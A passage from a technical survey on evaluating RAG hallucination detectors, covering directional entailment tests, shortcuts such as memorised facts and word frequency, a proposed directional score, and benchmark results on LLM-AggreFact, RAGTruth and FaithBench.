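Later language models also respond to order where they shouldn't. In *Math Natural Language Inference*, models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3 judged 49 of 495 contradictions differently when the premise and hypothesis were swapped, although the paper also describes the total as five times 93, which is 465. The effect on a two-label detector is probably smaller than this rate suggests. In the paper's main test, eight of ten models never mistook a contradiction for an entailment, so most of the changes were probably between contradiction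 and neutral, which both count as unsupported.

### Levy/Holt and BoOQA

Most NLI data sets give each pair in only one order, but Levy/Holt gives both. The premise and hypothesis each have one predicate and share the same two names or nouns. For example, "Geysers are common to New Zealand" entails "Geysers are found in New Zealand", and the data set also contains the reverse, labelled as not entailed.

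Li, Hosseini and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference*, divided its test set into four groups:

| Group | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One-way entailment, in the right order | 892 | shopped in → went to |
| One-way entailment, reversed | 892 | went to → shopped in |
| Paraphrase | 1,939 | arrived at → got to |
| Unrelated | 9,198 | shopped in → fell ill in |

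About 71% of the pairs are unrelated, so a model can do well on the full set by recognising related predicates. Li and colleagues showed this with RoBERTa, a model of the same type as BERT. Their measure is normalised AUC,

AUC_norm = (AUC − ξ) / (1 − ξ),

where AUC is the area under a precision-recall curve and ξ is the share of pairs that are true entailments. Chance gives 0% and perfect separation gives 100%. When they trained RoBERTa only to tell paraphrases from unrelated pairs, it scored 61.3% on the full test set and 0.2% on the 1,784 one-way pairs.

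Training on one-way pairs raised the score on them to 82.9%. When the researchers replaced every premise with the word "true" and trained the model on the hypotheses alone, it still reached 48.9%, so much of the answer could be inferred from the wording of the hypothesis. The model trained on one-way pairs scored only 24.7% on the full test set, so it had probably learned the quirks of those pairs more than the direction of entailment.

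Li and colleagues built BoOQA (Boolean Open QA) from English and Chinese news so that it would share no such quirks with the usual training data. A program takes a statement from the news, such as "John goes to IKEA", and replaces the verb with a more specific one to make a false statement, such as "John drives to IKEA". The more specific verb must appear elsewhere in the news, but not with the same people and things within the same three days. The model then judges both statements against other sentences about John and IKEA from those days. The English test set has 21,773 true statements and 36,755 false ones.

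The false statements resemble the hallucinations that matter in RAG because each adds a plausible detail. RoBERTa, trained on all of Levy/Holt, scored 25.6% on the English set. A version that read each pair in both orders, and so could not use direction, scored 26.2%. Entailment graphs scored up to 34.5%. These graphs connect predicates with one-way links based on patterns in large text collections, but they lack many rare predicates.

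BoOQA also has weaknesses. It assumes that a detail missing from the news is false. A model trained on its hypotheses alone scores 51.0% in English and 84.2% in Chinese, so BoOQA shouldn't serve as both training and test data. It also doesn't test the same two texts in both orders, so it measures accuracy where direction matters but doesn't cleanly isolate whether a detector respects direction.

### Claims the model remembers

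A language model used as a detector can get the direction right because it has memorized which claims are true. In the New Zealand example, a model may have memorized that geysers are found there but not that they are common there. It then accepts the entailment in the correct direction and rejects the reverse without using the premise in either case.

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested whether entailment judgments by LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B depend on whether the model classifies the hypothesis as true. They first prompted each model to classify each hypothesis as true, false or unknown. They then replaced the predicate in its premise with a random one. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", while the hypothesis remained "George Bush is a politician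 from Texas". Almost none of the new premises should entail their hypotheses, although a manual check found that 9.6% did by accident. LLaMA-65B was 1.9 times as likely to label a hypothesis as entailed if it had earlier classified it as true. The ratio was 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B.

The researchers also split the one-way pairs in Levy/Holt by whether the model's memory pointed to the correct label. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with later models and no worked examples in the prompt. The figures are normalised AUC.

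| Model | Study | Memory agrees with the label | Memory disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | McKenna and colleagues | 65.5% | 8.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | McKenna and colleagues | 85.0% | 10.8% |
| PaLM-540B | McKenna and colleagues | 79.1% | 31.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Liu and colleagues | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | Liu and colleagues | 81.1% | 0.0% |

The last two models did no better on the pairs where memory misleads than if they had accepted everything. An average over all the pairs would hide this. In RAG, the dangerous cases are those where the source and the model's memory differ, such as when a shop has just changed its return period.

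Names seem to trigger recall of memorised information. When McKenna and colleagues replaced names with labels such as "location X", the scores on misleading pairs rose to 34.4% for LLaMA, 18.8% for GPT-3.5 and 46.6% for PaLM. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the entailments with the original names, but only 66.5% when they were replaced with rare real names and 55.3% with well-known ones, although the names made no difference to the correct answer. Telling the models to ignore memorised information had little effect.

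Testing both orders exposes some of this reliance on memory. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", but not the reverse, since a company can own what it founded. A model that relies on memory accepts both orders because both statements are true, so it makes one error. With "Apple bought Samsung" and "Apple owns Samsung", both statements are false, so it rejects both orders and again makes one error. It gets both orders right only if it has memorized the more general statement and not the specific one, as with the geysers.

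Detectors can judge a claim against the source instead of relying on remembered facts. HHEM-2.1-Open gives "The capital of France is Paris" a score of 0.011 when the source names Berlin. *RAGognizer* (2026) describes a detector built into the answering model and tests it on passages that contradict what the model knows. It reached an AUROC of 0.938 on these passages, and only the specialised checker MiniCheck-7B did better. In *Math Natural Language Inference*, four models received the same irrelevant premise, "Right adjoints preserve limits", with all 279 hypotheses, and labelled between 96% and 100% of them neutral. But many of those hypotheses concern the contents of particular research papers, so the models had less remembered knowledge to draw on.

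### Common words in the claim

Word frequency offers another shortcut. General verbs are usually more common than specific ones, so a model that accepts a claim whenever its wording is more common than the source's will often get the direction right. For example, "whisper" entails "talk", and "talk" is the more common verb. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, compared pairs of specific and general verbs from the dictionary database WordNet and found that the general ones were about three times as frequent on average.

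McKenna and colleagues had already found that models use this pattern. They used random premises and masked names so that neither entailment nor memory could help much. LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM were still 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely, respectively, to accept a hypothesis if its wording was more common than the premise's.

Cheng and colleagues tested four later models on Levy/Holt, separating the pairs where word frequency predicted the right label from those where it predicted the wrong one. They then fine-tuned the models on entailment pairs and tested them again. The table gives the models' AUC in percent.

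| Model | Before training, frequency helps | Before training, frequency misleads | After training, frequency helps | After training, frequency misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

Training widened the gap between pairs where frequency helps and pairs where it misleads for every model. Mistral-7B gained 18 points on the first kind and less than 2 on the second. Two of the models got slightly worse on the misleading pairs. Most of the improvement came from pairs where the shortcut also gives the right answer, so a developer who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that training had taught the models entailment. Cheng and colleagues also trained two models on the ordinary NLI data sets RTE and MNLI, and the gap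 widened there too, though by less.

The training pairs in the table came from entailment graphs and were deliberately counterfactual, to discourage reliance on memory. They seem to have strengthened reliance on word frequency instead. Liu and colleagues found the same trade-off with a different method, in which the model replaces the names in a premise until it has about ten versions that it classifies as true. It then tests entailment on each version and averages the results. If the premise is true, a hypothesis that follows from it should be true as well, so memory becomes useful evidence. On the pairs where memory had led to wrong answers, this raised Llama-3-70B's score from 0.0% to 23.8%, but on the others the score fell from 81.1% to 69.6%. The method also made the model more dependent on word frequency. A test of direction should therefore control for memory and word frequency at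 once.

### Tests of models from 2026

The closest tests of recent models concern logical consistency. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) uses 350 questions and four reformulations of each. One type of reformulation is the contrapositive, which swaps the two parts of a conditional and negates both, so "If it is raining, then the ground is wet" becomes "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". The same reversal under negation makes "I did not visit the United States" entail "I did not visit Iowa".

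The table shows how often models answered both the original question and its contrapositive version correctly.

| Model | Both correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 94.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.9% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% |

GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, so its errors come from the reformulation. Changing sentences to the passive voice hardly affected it, which suggests that the logical change caused the errors.

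More reasoning can improve a model's consistency on some types of question and reduce it on others. At high effort, GPT-5.4 was fully consistent on 98% of the question groups about conditional fallacies, up from 84%, and on 94% of those with nested negation, up from 50%. But on groups about quantifiers such as "all" and "some", the share fell from 92% to 20%. The model answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 quantifier questions, and was wrong every time. In a hallucination detector, this kind of error would cause false alarms on supported claims. Operators should therefore test a model at the reasoning setting they use in production.

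Other work looks at relations that have an inverse, such as "before" and "after". *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes problems that restate some premises by using the inverse relation and swapping the names, so that "Ann arrived before Ruth" becomes "Ruth arrived after Ann", which means the same thing. On before-and-after problems restated this way, GPT-5's accuracy was 90.5% under one test protocol and 82.8% under another.

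These results show that strong models still make errors when word order and negation determine the answer. They don't measure the main risk in RAG, which is accepting a specific claim when the source supports only a more general one. Gu and Chen's questions also come from templates, and the models date from April 2026 or earlier. Operators who want to know how a particular detector handles direction will probably have to test it themselves.

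### A score for directional pairs

A useless detector can score respectably on ordinary accuracy measures. In *Talking the Talk Does Not Entail Walking the Walk*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2024) gave eight language models pairs of verbs and asked whether not doing one entails not doing the other. Half the pairs had an entailment. Without examples in the prompt, Vicuna answered yes every time, which gave it an accuracy of 50% but an F1 of 0.667. NeuralChat had a higher accuracy, 62%, but an F1 of only 0.442. The pairs without an entailment were mostly unrelated verbs, not related verbs in the wrong order, so a model could do well just by recognising related meanings.

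A better score compares the detector with itself. Take n directional pairs in which Aᵢ entails Bᵢ but not the reverse. Let v(source, claim) be 1 if the detector accepts the claim and 0 if it flags it. The directional score is

D = (1/n) Σᵢ [v(Aᵢ, Bᵢ) − v(Bᵢ, Aᵢ)].

A pair contributes 1 if the detector is right in both orders, −1 if it is wrong in both, and 0 if it gives the same verdict in both. A perfect detector scores 1, and an otherwise perfect detector with its two inputs swapped scores −1. Any symmetric detector scores 0 at any threshold, because v(Aᵢ, Bᵢ) and v(Bᵢ, Aᵢ) are equal. A detector that accepts everything or flags everything also scores 0, and random verdicts average 0.

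Accuracy over the whole set is (1 + D)/2, counting two verdicts per pair. A symmetric detector has D = 0, so its accuracy on such pairs is 50%.

Suppose a detector judges 100 pairs as follows:

| Verdicts | Pairs | Contribution to D |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 70 | +0.70 |
| Accepts both | 20 | 0 |
| Flags both | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong in both orders | 4 | −0.04 |

D is 0.66 and accuracy is 83%. The counts are worth reporting alongside D because accepting both orders misses a hallucination, while flagging both raises a false alarm. Raising the threshold may correct some of the 20 pairs accepted in both orders, but it may also add to the 6 flagged in both.

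If r is the share of pairs the detector gets right in both orders and w is the share it gets wrong in both, the standard error of D is √((r + w − D²)/n). Here the standard error is about 0.055, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.77. With 400 pairs and the same proportions, the margin of error would shrink from 0.11 to about 0.05.

The function v should be the whole detector as the operator will use it, including any code around the model, because that code can make the result the same in both orders even when the model's scores differ. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) describes an evaluation that runs an NLI model from reference to output and from output to reference, and uses the higher entailment probability. This is reasonable for checking whether an explanation is compatible with a reference meaning, which is the evaluation's purpose, but it would be a serious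 mistake in a hallucination detector. With HHEM-2.1-Open's scores for California and the United States, it would give 0.647 in both orders, and the detector would accept the invented detail.

### An illustrative test procedure

The following procedure is an illustration, not an established benchmark. It uses D to separate entailment from the shortcuts.

The core of the test is a set of minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one word. The pairs fall into four equal groups, based on whether the sentences contain negation, which reverses the direction of entailment, and whether the specific verb is rarer or more common than the general one. For example, "buy" is more specific than "acquire", since a person can also acquire something by inheriting it, but "buy" is the more common word.

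| Group | Text A | Text B, which A entails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ona Trell whispered to the guide. | Ona Trell talked to the guide. |
| 2 | Ona Trell did not talk to the guide. | Ona Trell did not whisper to the guide. |
| 3 | Ona Trell bought the mill. | Ona Trell acquired the mill. |
| 4 | Ona Trell did not acquire the mill. | Ona Trell did not buy the mill. |

The steps are:

1. Write at least 100 pairs for each group, with many different verbs and nouns. Check the word frequencies against a published list. Have two people judge every pair in both orders, and discard any pair on which they disagree.
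2. Use invented names, so that the detector can't remember whether a statement is true. Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, use a similar control. Their benchmark has 5,457 examples of relations such as "mother" and "child", and they replace the original names with synthetic or masked ones.
3. Run each pair in both orders at the threshold the live system will use, and calculate D for each group.
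4. Run each sentence against an exact copy of itself. The detector should accept nearly all of these. In *Math Natural Language Inference*, models failed to recognise that a statement entails itself in 3 of 2,312 cases, so more than a few failures would suggest a fault in the prompt or the code.

The copies also keep a detector from passing by judging only the claim. "Ona Trell whispered to the guide" is supported when the source is the same sentence and unsupported when the source says only that she talked, so a verdict based on the claim alone must be wrong in one of the two cases.

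The four groups give different shortcuts different patterns of scores:

| Detector | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges entailment correctly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses any symmetric score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts claims with commoner wording | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Accepts more general terms, ignores negation | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Has its inputs reversed | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

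Both asymmetric shortcuts would get full marks on a test with only the first group. The California example has this weakness, as does any test set written by making sentences more general in the most natural way. Real detectors will show mixtures of these patterns. For example, a detector with scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2 handles simple statements well but has trouble with negation, so it would be a poor choice for checking answers about insurance exclusions.

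Invented words can make the control stricter because the detector can't rely on how common the words are or how they have been used before. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* includes made-up relations such as "vorpward of" and "morpward of", and states the rule that connects them in the context. A directional pair can do the same by beginning both sources with "Every florn is a tesk, but not every tesk is a florn". "Ona bought a florn" then supports "Ona bought a tesk", but not the reverse.

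False premises need a separate test set about real, well-known facts, because a detector has learned nothing about invented names that could conflict with the source. For each fact, the tester writes a source that contradicts it and two claims, one repeating the source and one stating the fact. If the source reads "The capital of France is Berlin", the detector should accept "The capital of France is Berlin" and flag "The capital of France is Paris". The score is the share of false but supported claims the detector accepts minus the share of true but unsupported claims it accepts. A sound detector scores 1, and one that relies only on memory scores −1.

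Both claims are necessary because a detector that flagged every claim would pass a test that used only the Paris claim. Vectara publishes HHEM-2.1-Open's score for that claim only. The Paris claim also conflicts with the source, so a detector that can only recognise contradictions would flag it. Adding sources that don't address the claim, such as a passage about the trams of Lyon, would expose this kind of detector.

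A few of the directional pairs should have false premises. Liu and colleagues give the example "If lions are fed on hay, then lions eat hay". This entailment holds, but the reverse doesn't, because a lion might find the hay for itself. A detector that relies on memorized facts will flag both orders because both conflict with the fact that lions eat meat, so its D will be 0.

### Long documents and short claims

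Exchanging the source and the claim in existing RAG examples, instead of using minimal pairs, gives a misleading result because the two texts differ greatly in length. Suppose a source has 800 words and a supported claim has 12. A claim that short almost never entails the whole source, so the correct verdict is "unsupported" for practically every exchanged pair. A program that accepted a claim whenever it was shorter than its source would therefore get D = 1 without reading either text.

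A poor result would be equally hard to interpret. Developers usually train detectors on long sources and short claims, so a very long claim differs from the training data. The software may also cut the claim off at the length limit, so that the detector judges only the beginning. An error might then come from unfamiliar or truncated input rather than an inability to distinguish direction. Li and colleagues list length among the features that models are known to exploit in general NLI data.

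The solution is to keep the source long and the claim short in both orders. The tester takes a background document N that has no bearing on the pair, inserts A into it and checks the claim B. The tester then puts B in the same place and checks the claim A:

D_doc = (1/n) Σᵢ [v(Nᵢ + Aᵢ, Bᵢ) − v(Nᵢ + Bᵢ, Aᵢ)].

If A is "Ona Trell bought the mill" and B is "Ona Trell acquired the mill", both sources have the same number of words, as do both claims, and the only difference is which verb is in the source. Putting the source sentence near the beginning of some documents and near the end of others will also show whether the detector overlooks evidence in certain positions.

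This version is closer to real use, but it loses part of the mathematical guarantee because the two comparisons no longer involve the same two texts, so a symmetric score can differ slightly between them. Word-set overlap is still identical if neither "bought" nor "acquired" occurs in N, but embedding scores can differ because the background may happen to be closer to one verb than to the other. Varying the background documents should cancel out most of these differences. Running both versions is best because the bare sentences test whether the detector distinguishes direction at all, while the documents test whether it still does so when it has to find the relevant sentence first.

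## Measuring accuracy on retrieval-augmented answers

Minimal pairs isolate a single skill. To measure how many hallucinations a detector catches in ordinary answers, researchers run it on answers that language models wrote and people labelled. The result depends partly on which answers are in the test set and how closely the annotators read them.

### How people label the answers

The main public leaderboard for this task is LLM-AggreFact, which began with *MiniCheck*. Each example consists of a document, a claim and a human-annotated label, which is 1 if the document supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. Language models wrote most of the claims without being told to make mistakes, so the errors are natural, unlike those in HaluEval.

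The leaderboard now combines eleven data sets. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports 29,320 claims in the test split, 16,371 of them from RAGTruth. The leaderboard score is the plain average of the balanced accuracies on each data set, so the 358 claims in WiCE, a set of Wikipedia sentences, count as much as all the claims in RAGTruth. Several of the sets contain summaries of news or meetings, and in others the evidence comes from a search made after the model had answered. An operator of a RAG system should therefore look at the results for RAGTruth, ClaimVerify, LFQA and ExpertQA as well as the average.

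*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu et al., 2024) has more detailed labels. It contains 17,790 answers from six language models, each given the same 2,965 tasks. Each task was to answer a question from three retrieved passages, describe a business from structured data, or summarise a news story. Two annotators marked every hallucinated span in each answer, and a third reviewed the answers on which they differed considerably. The first two agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination and 78.8% of the time on the spans.

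The annotators also sorted the spans into conflicts with the source and "baseless" additions, and divided each group into evident and subtle cases. In one evident addition, the source data list takeout for a restaurant and the answer has "takeout and delivery". In a subtle one, a recipe calls for onions and the answer has "cooked onions". Additions were much more common than conflicts, especially in answers to questions, which makes RAGTruth a good source of errors that a contradiction detector would miss.

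### What a fixed order leaves untested

Every example in these sets has the source as premise and the answer as hypothesis, and none is repeated in reverse order. The benchmarks can still reveal a bug that reverses a detector's inputs, because the detector would do badly on them.

Labelled answers can't show whether a good score comes from judging entailment. For example, RAGScope's count of uncovered words did fairly well on RAGTruth without any model of meaning. Yet it would get a directional score of 0 on sentence pairs that differ only in a word such as "whispered" or "talked", because each sentence has one word that the other lacks. An operator therefore needs directional pairs as well as labelled answers.

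### HHEM-2.1-Open on RAGTruth

Vectara reports its open detector's results on RAGTruth's question-answering and summarization tasks only as percentages. The test set has 900 answers for each task, and the percentages correspond to the counts in this table.

| | Questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers | 160 | 204 |
| Of these, flagged | 87 | 65 |
| Recall | 54.4% | 31.9% |
| Supported answers | 740 | 696 |
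| Of these, wrongly flagged | 43 | 21 |
| False alarm rate | 5.8% | 3.0% |
| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | 66.9% | 75.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | 74.3% | 64.4% |

The detector misses almost half of the hallucinated answers to questions and two-thirds of the hallucinated summaries. Its ordinary accuracy on questions looks better, at about 87%, but a program that accepted every answer would score about 82% on that measure and 50% on balanced accuracy.

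Balanced accuracy can also hide differences in the kinds of errors models make. Vectara reports that HHEM-2.1-Open beats a 2023 version of GPT-4 by 0.17 percentage points on questions. GPT-4's percentages correspond to 91 hallucinations caught and 64 false alarms, which is four more hallucinations caught and 21 more false alarms than HHEM-2.1-Open. Which model is preferable depends on how harmful a missed hallucination is compared with a false alarm.

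Vectara's paid detector, HHEM-2.3, does much better on summaries than the open version. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* reports recall of at least 75.8% for HHEM-2.3 at every source length tested, and no more than 37.7% for the open version. The open version gave hallucinated summaries a median score of at least 0.643, so more than half of them passed at the usual threshold of 0.5.

Vectara suggests that the open model has trouble with long sources because the T5 model it is based on was trained mostly on short texts. The evidence is mixed. The open model's balanced accuracy on interview summaries fell from 71.6% for shorter sources to 62.6% for longer ones, but on meeting summaries it rose from 63.4% to 78.6%.

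### When hallucinations are rare

Precision depends on how common hallucinations are. About 17.8% of the answers to RAGTruth's test questions contain one, and two-thirds of HHEM-2.1-Open's flags on those answers are correct. A better answering model produces fewer hallucinations to detect and more supported answers that could be wrongly flagged.

The false alarm rate follows from the published figures. Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall r and 1 − a, where a is the false alarm rate, so

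a = 1 + r − 2 × (balanced accuracy) = 1 + 0.544 − 2 × 0.743 = 0.058.

Suppose that 5% of a system's answers are hallucinated. This rate is realistic because, according to the original labels, GPT-4 hallucinated in 48 of its 989 answers to RAGTruth questions. Out of 1,000 answers, the detector would then flag 27 of the 50 hallucinated ones and 55 of the 950 supported ones. Only 27 of the 82 flags, or about one in three, would be correct.

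For any share π of hallucinated answers, the formula is

precision = rπ / (rπ + a(1 − π)).

| Hallucinated answers | Flags that are correct | Hallucinations among answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 33% | 2.5% |
| 17.8% | 67% | 9.5% |
| 30% | 80% | 17% |

The last column shows why the check can be worth running even when most flags are wrong. At a 5% base rate, withholding every flagged answer halves the hallucination rate among the answers users see, but the system also withholds about 6% of its good answers.

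The share of answers a detector flags is also a poor estimate of how many are hallucinated. In this example it flags 8.2%, although the true rate is 5%. If q is the share flagged, the corrected estimate is

π = (q − a) / (r − a),

which gives (0.082 − 0.058) / (0.544 − 0.058), or about 5%. The correction works only if r and a are right for the traffic in question. It matters for comparisons of language models too, because a leaderboard that runs on a detector publishes q. Hobbs and Hinson cite Vectara's table of 22 October 2026, which puts the rate in summaries between 6.5% and 19.2% for the latest models of four large developers, OpenAI and Google among them. Those figures include the detector's own errors.

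### The strongest detectors of 2026

"Decision models" held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard in November 2026. These models return a probability for each possible answer to a fixed question, such as whether a document supports a claim, instead of writing text. The table gives balanced accuracy for the six leading published systems and for GauntletScore, which combines two decision models with a general-purpose language model. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore.

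| System | Developer | Parameters | Average of 11 sets | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | Genstrata | – | 79.5% | 87.8% |
| nimble-v4-max | Bespoke Labs | 27 billion | 79.5% | 90.5% |
| Clef | Cloudflare | 27 billion | 79.0% | 87.3% |
| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 27 billion | 78.7% | 89.0% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | TypeSafe | – | 78.7% | 87.0% |
| d1-ultra | Liquid AI | – | 78.5% | 89.2% |
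| nimble-v4 | Bespoke Labs | 9 billion | 77.8% | 88.9% |

The order of these systems means little, because GauntletScore's 95% confidence interval of 78.5% to 80.5% covers the averages of five of the six others. The nine-billion-parameter model is less than two points behind the leaders and ahead of several of them on RAGTruth, so it may be the best choice for an operator who wants to run a detector cheaply.

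The RAGTruth column isn't comparable with HHEM-2.1-Open's 74.3%, because LLM-AggreFact scores single claims and Vectara scored whole answers, over which errors accumulate. For example, one of the decision models inside GauntletScore accepts 92.7% of RAGTruth's supported claims. If its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one claim in 37% of fully supported answers with six claims.

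General-purpose language models do about as well as the specialised ones. Hobbs and Hinson tested a frontier model, which they don't name, with a single prompt on a balanced sample of 2,992 claims. The difference between its 79.6% and GauntletScore's 80.0% was within the margin of error. Its mistakes were of another kind than those of the decision models:

| Detector | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
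|---|---|---|---|
| First decision model | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Second decision model | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Frontier language model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

If 5% of claims were unsupported, about 25% of the first decision model's flags would be correct, compared with 17% of the frontier model's, but the frontier model would catch more hallucinations. Much of this difference may come from using a threshold of 0.5 for every model, since the same threshold can be stricter for one model than for another.

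An operator can adjust the threshold, but has to use local data to do it. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested Jev on 44 benchmarks for ten kinds of misbehaviour, including hallucination on LLM-AggreFact and RAGTruth. Jev's probabilities ranked cases well, with a median AUROC of 0.886 across all ten kinds. Their actual values were less reliable, because Jev's average score didn't match how common the misbehaviour was in each benchmark. Guo and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold on a handful of labelled examples, and found that ten could help where Jev flagged too little. However, choosing it this way slightly lowered F1 on the benchmarks with the most trustworthy labels.

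Progress on the leaderboard has been slow. In 2024, GPT-4 averaged 75.3% over the ten data sets then included, and nimble-v4-max averages 78.4% over the same ten. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, scores have barely changed. GPT-4 scored 59.2%, and the six leading systems of 2026 score between 59.0% and 60.6%. Since such different models score about the same, the problem may be in the labels. The annotators may have relied on something that isn't in the documents, or separated supported from unsupported claims in a way that no detector can predict.

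### FaithBench and FaithJudge

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) focuses on hard cases. Its authors took summaries by ten language models from Vectara's leaderboard and kept the groups in which five popular detectors disagreed most often. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled 660 summaries. They could mark a span "consistent", "unwanted", "benign" (a hallucination that a reader would find acceptable) or "questionable" (people might disagree about whether it is a hallucination).

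All the detectors scored close to chance. The best, GPT-4-Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 57.7%, and HHEM-2.1-Open had 51.4%. This is partly because of how the examples were selected. If two detectors disagree on every example, exactly one of them is right each time, so their average accuracy must be 50% however good they are on other material. But the MiniCheck models weren't used in the selection and scored only 50.5% to 55.0%, so the examples do seem to be hard. FaithBench is useful for comparing detectors on difficult summaries, but not for predicting how often they will fail on ordinary ones.

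The results were awkward for Vectara, whose leaderboard had used HHEM to compare language models since 2023. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) say they added a second method, FaithJudge, because of the limitations of existing detectors. FaithJudge is a language model that receives human-annotated examples of hallucinations along with the text it has to judge. The new leaderboard covers question answering and data-to-text tasks as well as summaries.

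The examples help. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) compares the balanced accuracy of FaithJudge with that of an ordinary prompt, using OpenAI's o3-mini with high reasoning effort as the judge in both cases.

| Test set | Ordinary prompt | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, questions | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| RAGTruth, summaries | 80.3% | 84.9% |
| RAGTruth, data-to-text | 75.1% | 85.1% |
| FaithBench | 65.2% | 77.6% |

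The gain is largest on FaithBench, where the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable is hardest to guess. The examples may work mainly by showing the judge where these annotators drew that boundary. Tamber and colleagues also found that FaithJudge tends to miss hallucinations, but flags more of them as the number of examples grows. It often classified benign hallucinations as consistent. Annotating examples is a small burden for a leaderboard that reuses the same sources, but a larger one for a live system that sees new documents every day.

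### Hallucinations that the annotators missed

Natural errors are easy to overlook in a fluent answer. In a sample of 408 answers and summaries from RAGTruth's test set, the original annotators marked 86 hallucinated spans. After two people independently reviewed the same texts, the new labels contained 865. Blue Guardrails released these labels as *ragtruth-plus-plus*, usually called RAGTruth++. Some of the tenfold increase may come from a stricter standard or from splitting long spans, but the original annotators clearly missed many hallucinations.

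Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, extended the review to 2,675 test answers. A language model flagged 1,546 answers where its label differed from the original, and two of the researchers read all of them. The resulting set, RAGTruth-Enhance, has 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original. This procedure misses errors where the model made the same mistake as the first annotators. Such errors seem to be rare, since a check of 70 answers where the model agreed with the original label found that more than 98% of the labels were right.

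Better labels make detectors look more cautious than they did before:

| Detector | Precision, RAGTruth++ | Recall, RAGTruth++ | Precision, RAGTruth-Enhance | Recall, RAGTruth-Enhance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara's hosted HHEM | 100% | 26.9% | 89.4% | 60.8% |
| LettuceDetect | 92.1% | 23.3% | 90.7% | 54.5% |
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 71.8% | 78.1% | 92.0% |
| RT4CHART with GLM-4.7 | 80.8% | 98.3% | 66.3% | 99.2% |

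On RAGTruth++, every answer that HHEM flagged contained a hallucination, but it missed nearly three-quarters of the hallucinated answers. LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth's original labels, so it may also miss the kinds of error that those annotators ignored.

RT4CHART, Yu and colleagues' own method, splits an answer into claims and has a language model check each one against overlapping sections of the source, then against the whole source. With GPT-4o mini, it reached an F1 of 77.6% on RAGTruth++, which they describe as an 83% improvement over the best competing detector, HHEM. A single prompt to the same model, without splitting the answer, reached 72.7%, so most of the advantage over HHEM comes from using a language model as the judge. Splitting helped much more with locating errors, raising F1 from 8.1% to 40.4%.

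Missing labels make detectors look less precise in older results than they really are. When a detector finds a hallucination that the annotators overlooked, the benchmark counts it as a false alarm. Niu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo caught 90.6% of the hallucinated answers to questions, but only 33.2% of its flags were counted as correct. Some of the other flags were probably correct too.

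The base-rate example has the same weakness. If some of HHEM-2.1-Open's 43 false alarms were real hallucinations, its false alarm rate is below 5.8%, and its recall is probably lower too, because there were more hallucinations to find. For instance, with a false alarm rate of 2% and a recall of 27%, about two in five flags would be correct at a 5% base rate, instead of one in three, but the detector would miss nearly three-quarters of the hallucinations.

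### Rating a whole answer at once

RAGTruth's annotators had to mark individual spans, but annotators for many other test sets gave each summary a single label. Under the usual definition, that label must be "unfaithful" if even one sentence lacks support. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether people apply this rule or accept a summary when most of it is right.

Five open-weight language models judged each sentence separately. Each summary was then scored by both the minimum of its sentence scores, which is 0 if any sentence fails, and their mean. A summary with one bad sentence out of three has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. If annotators follow the strict rule, their labels should correlate better with the minimum than with the mean.

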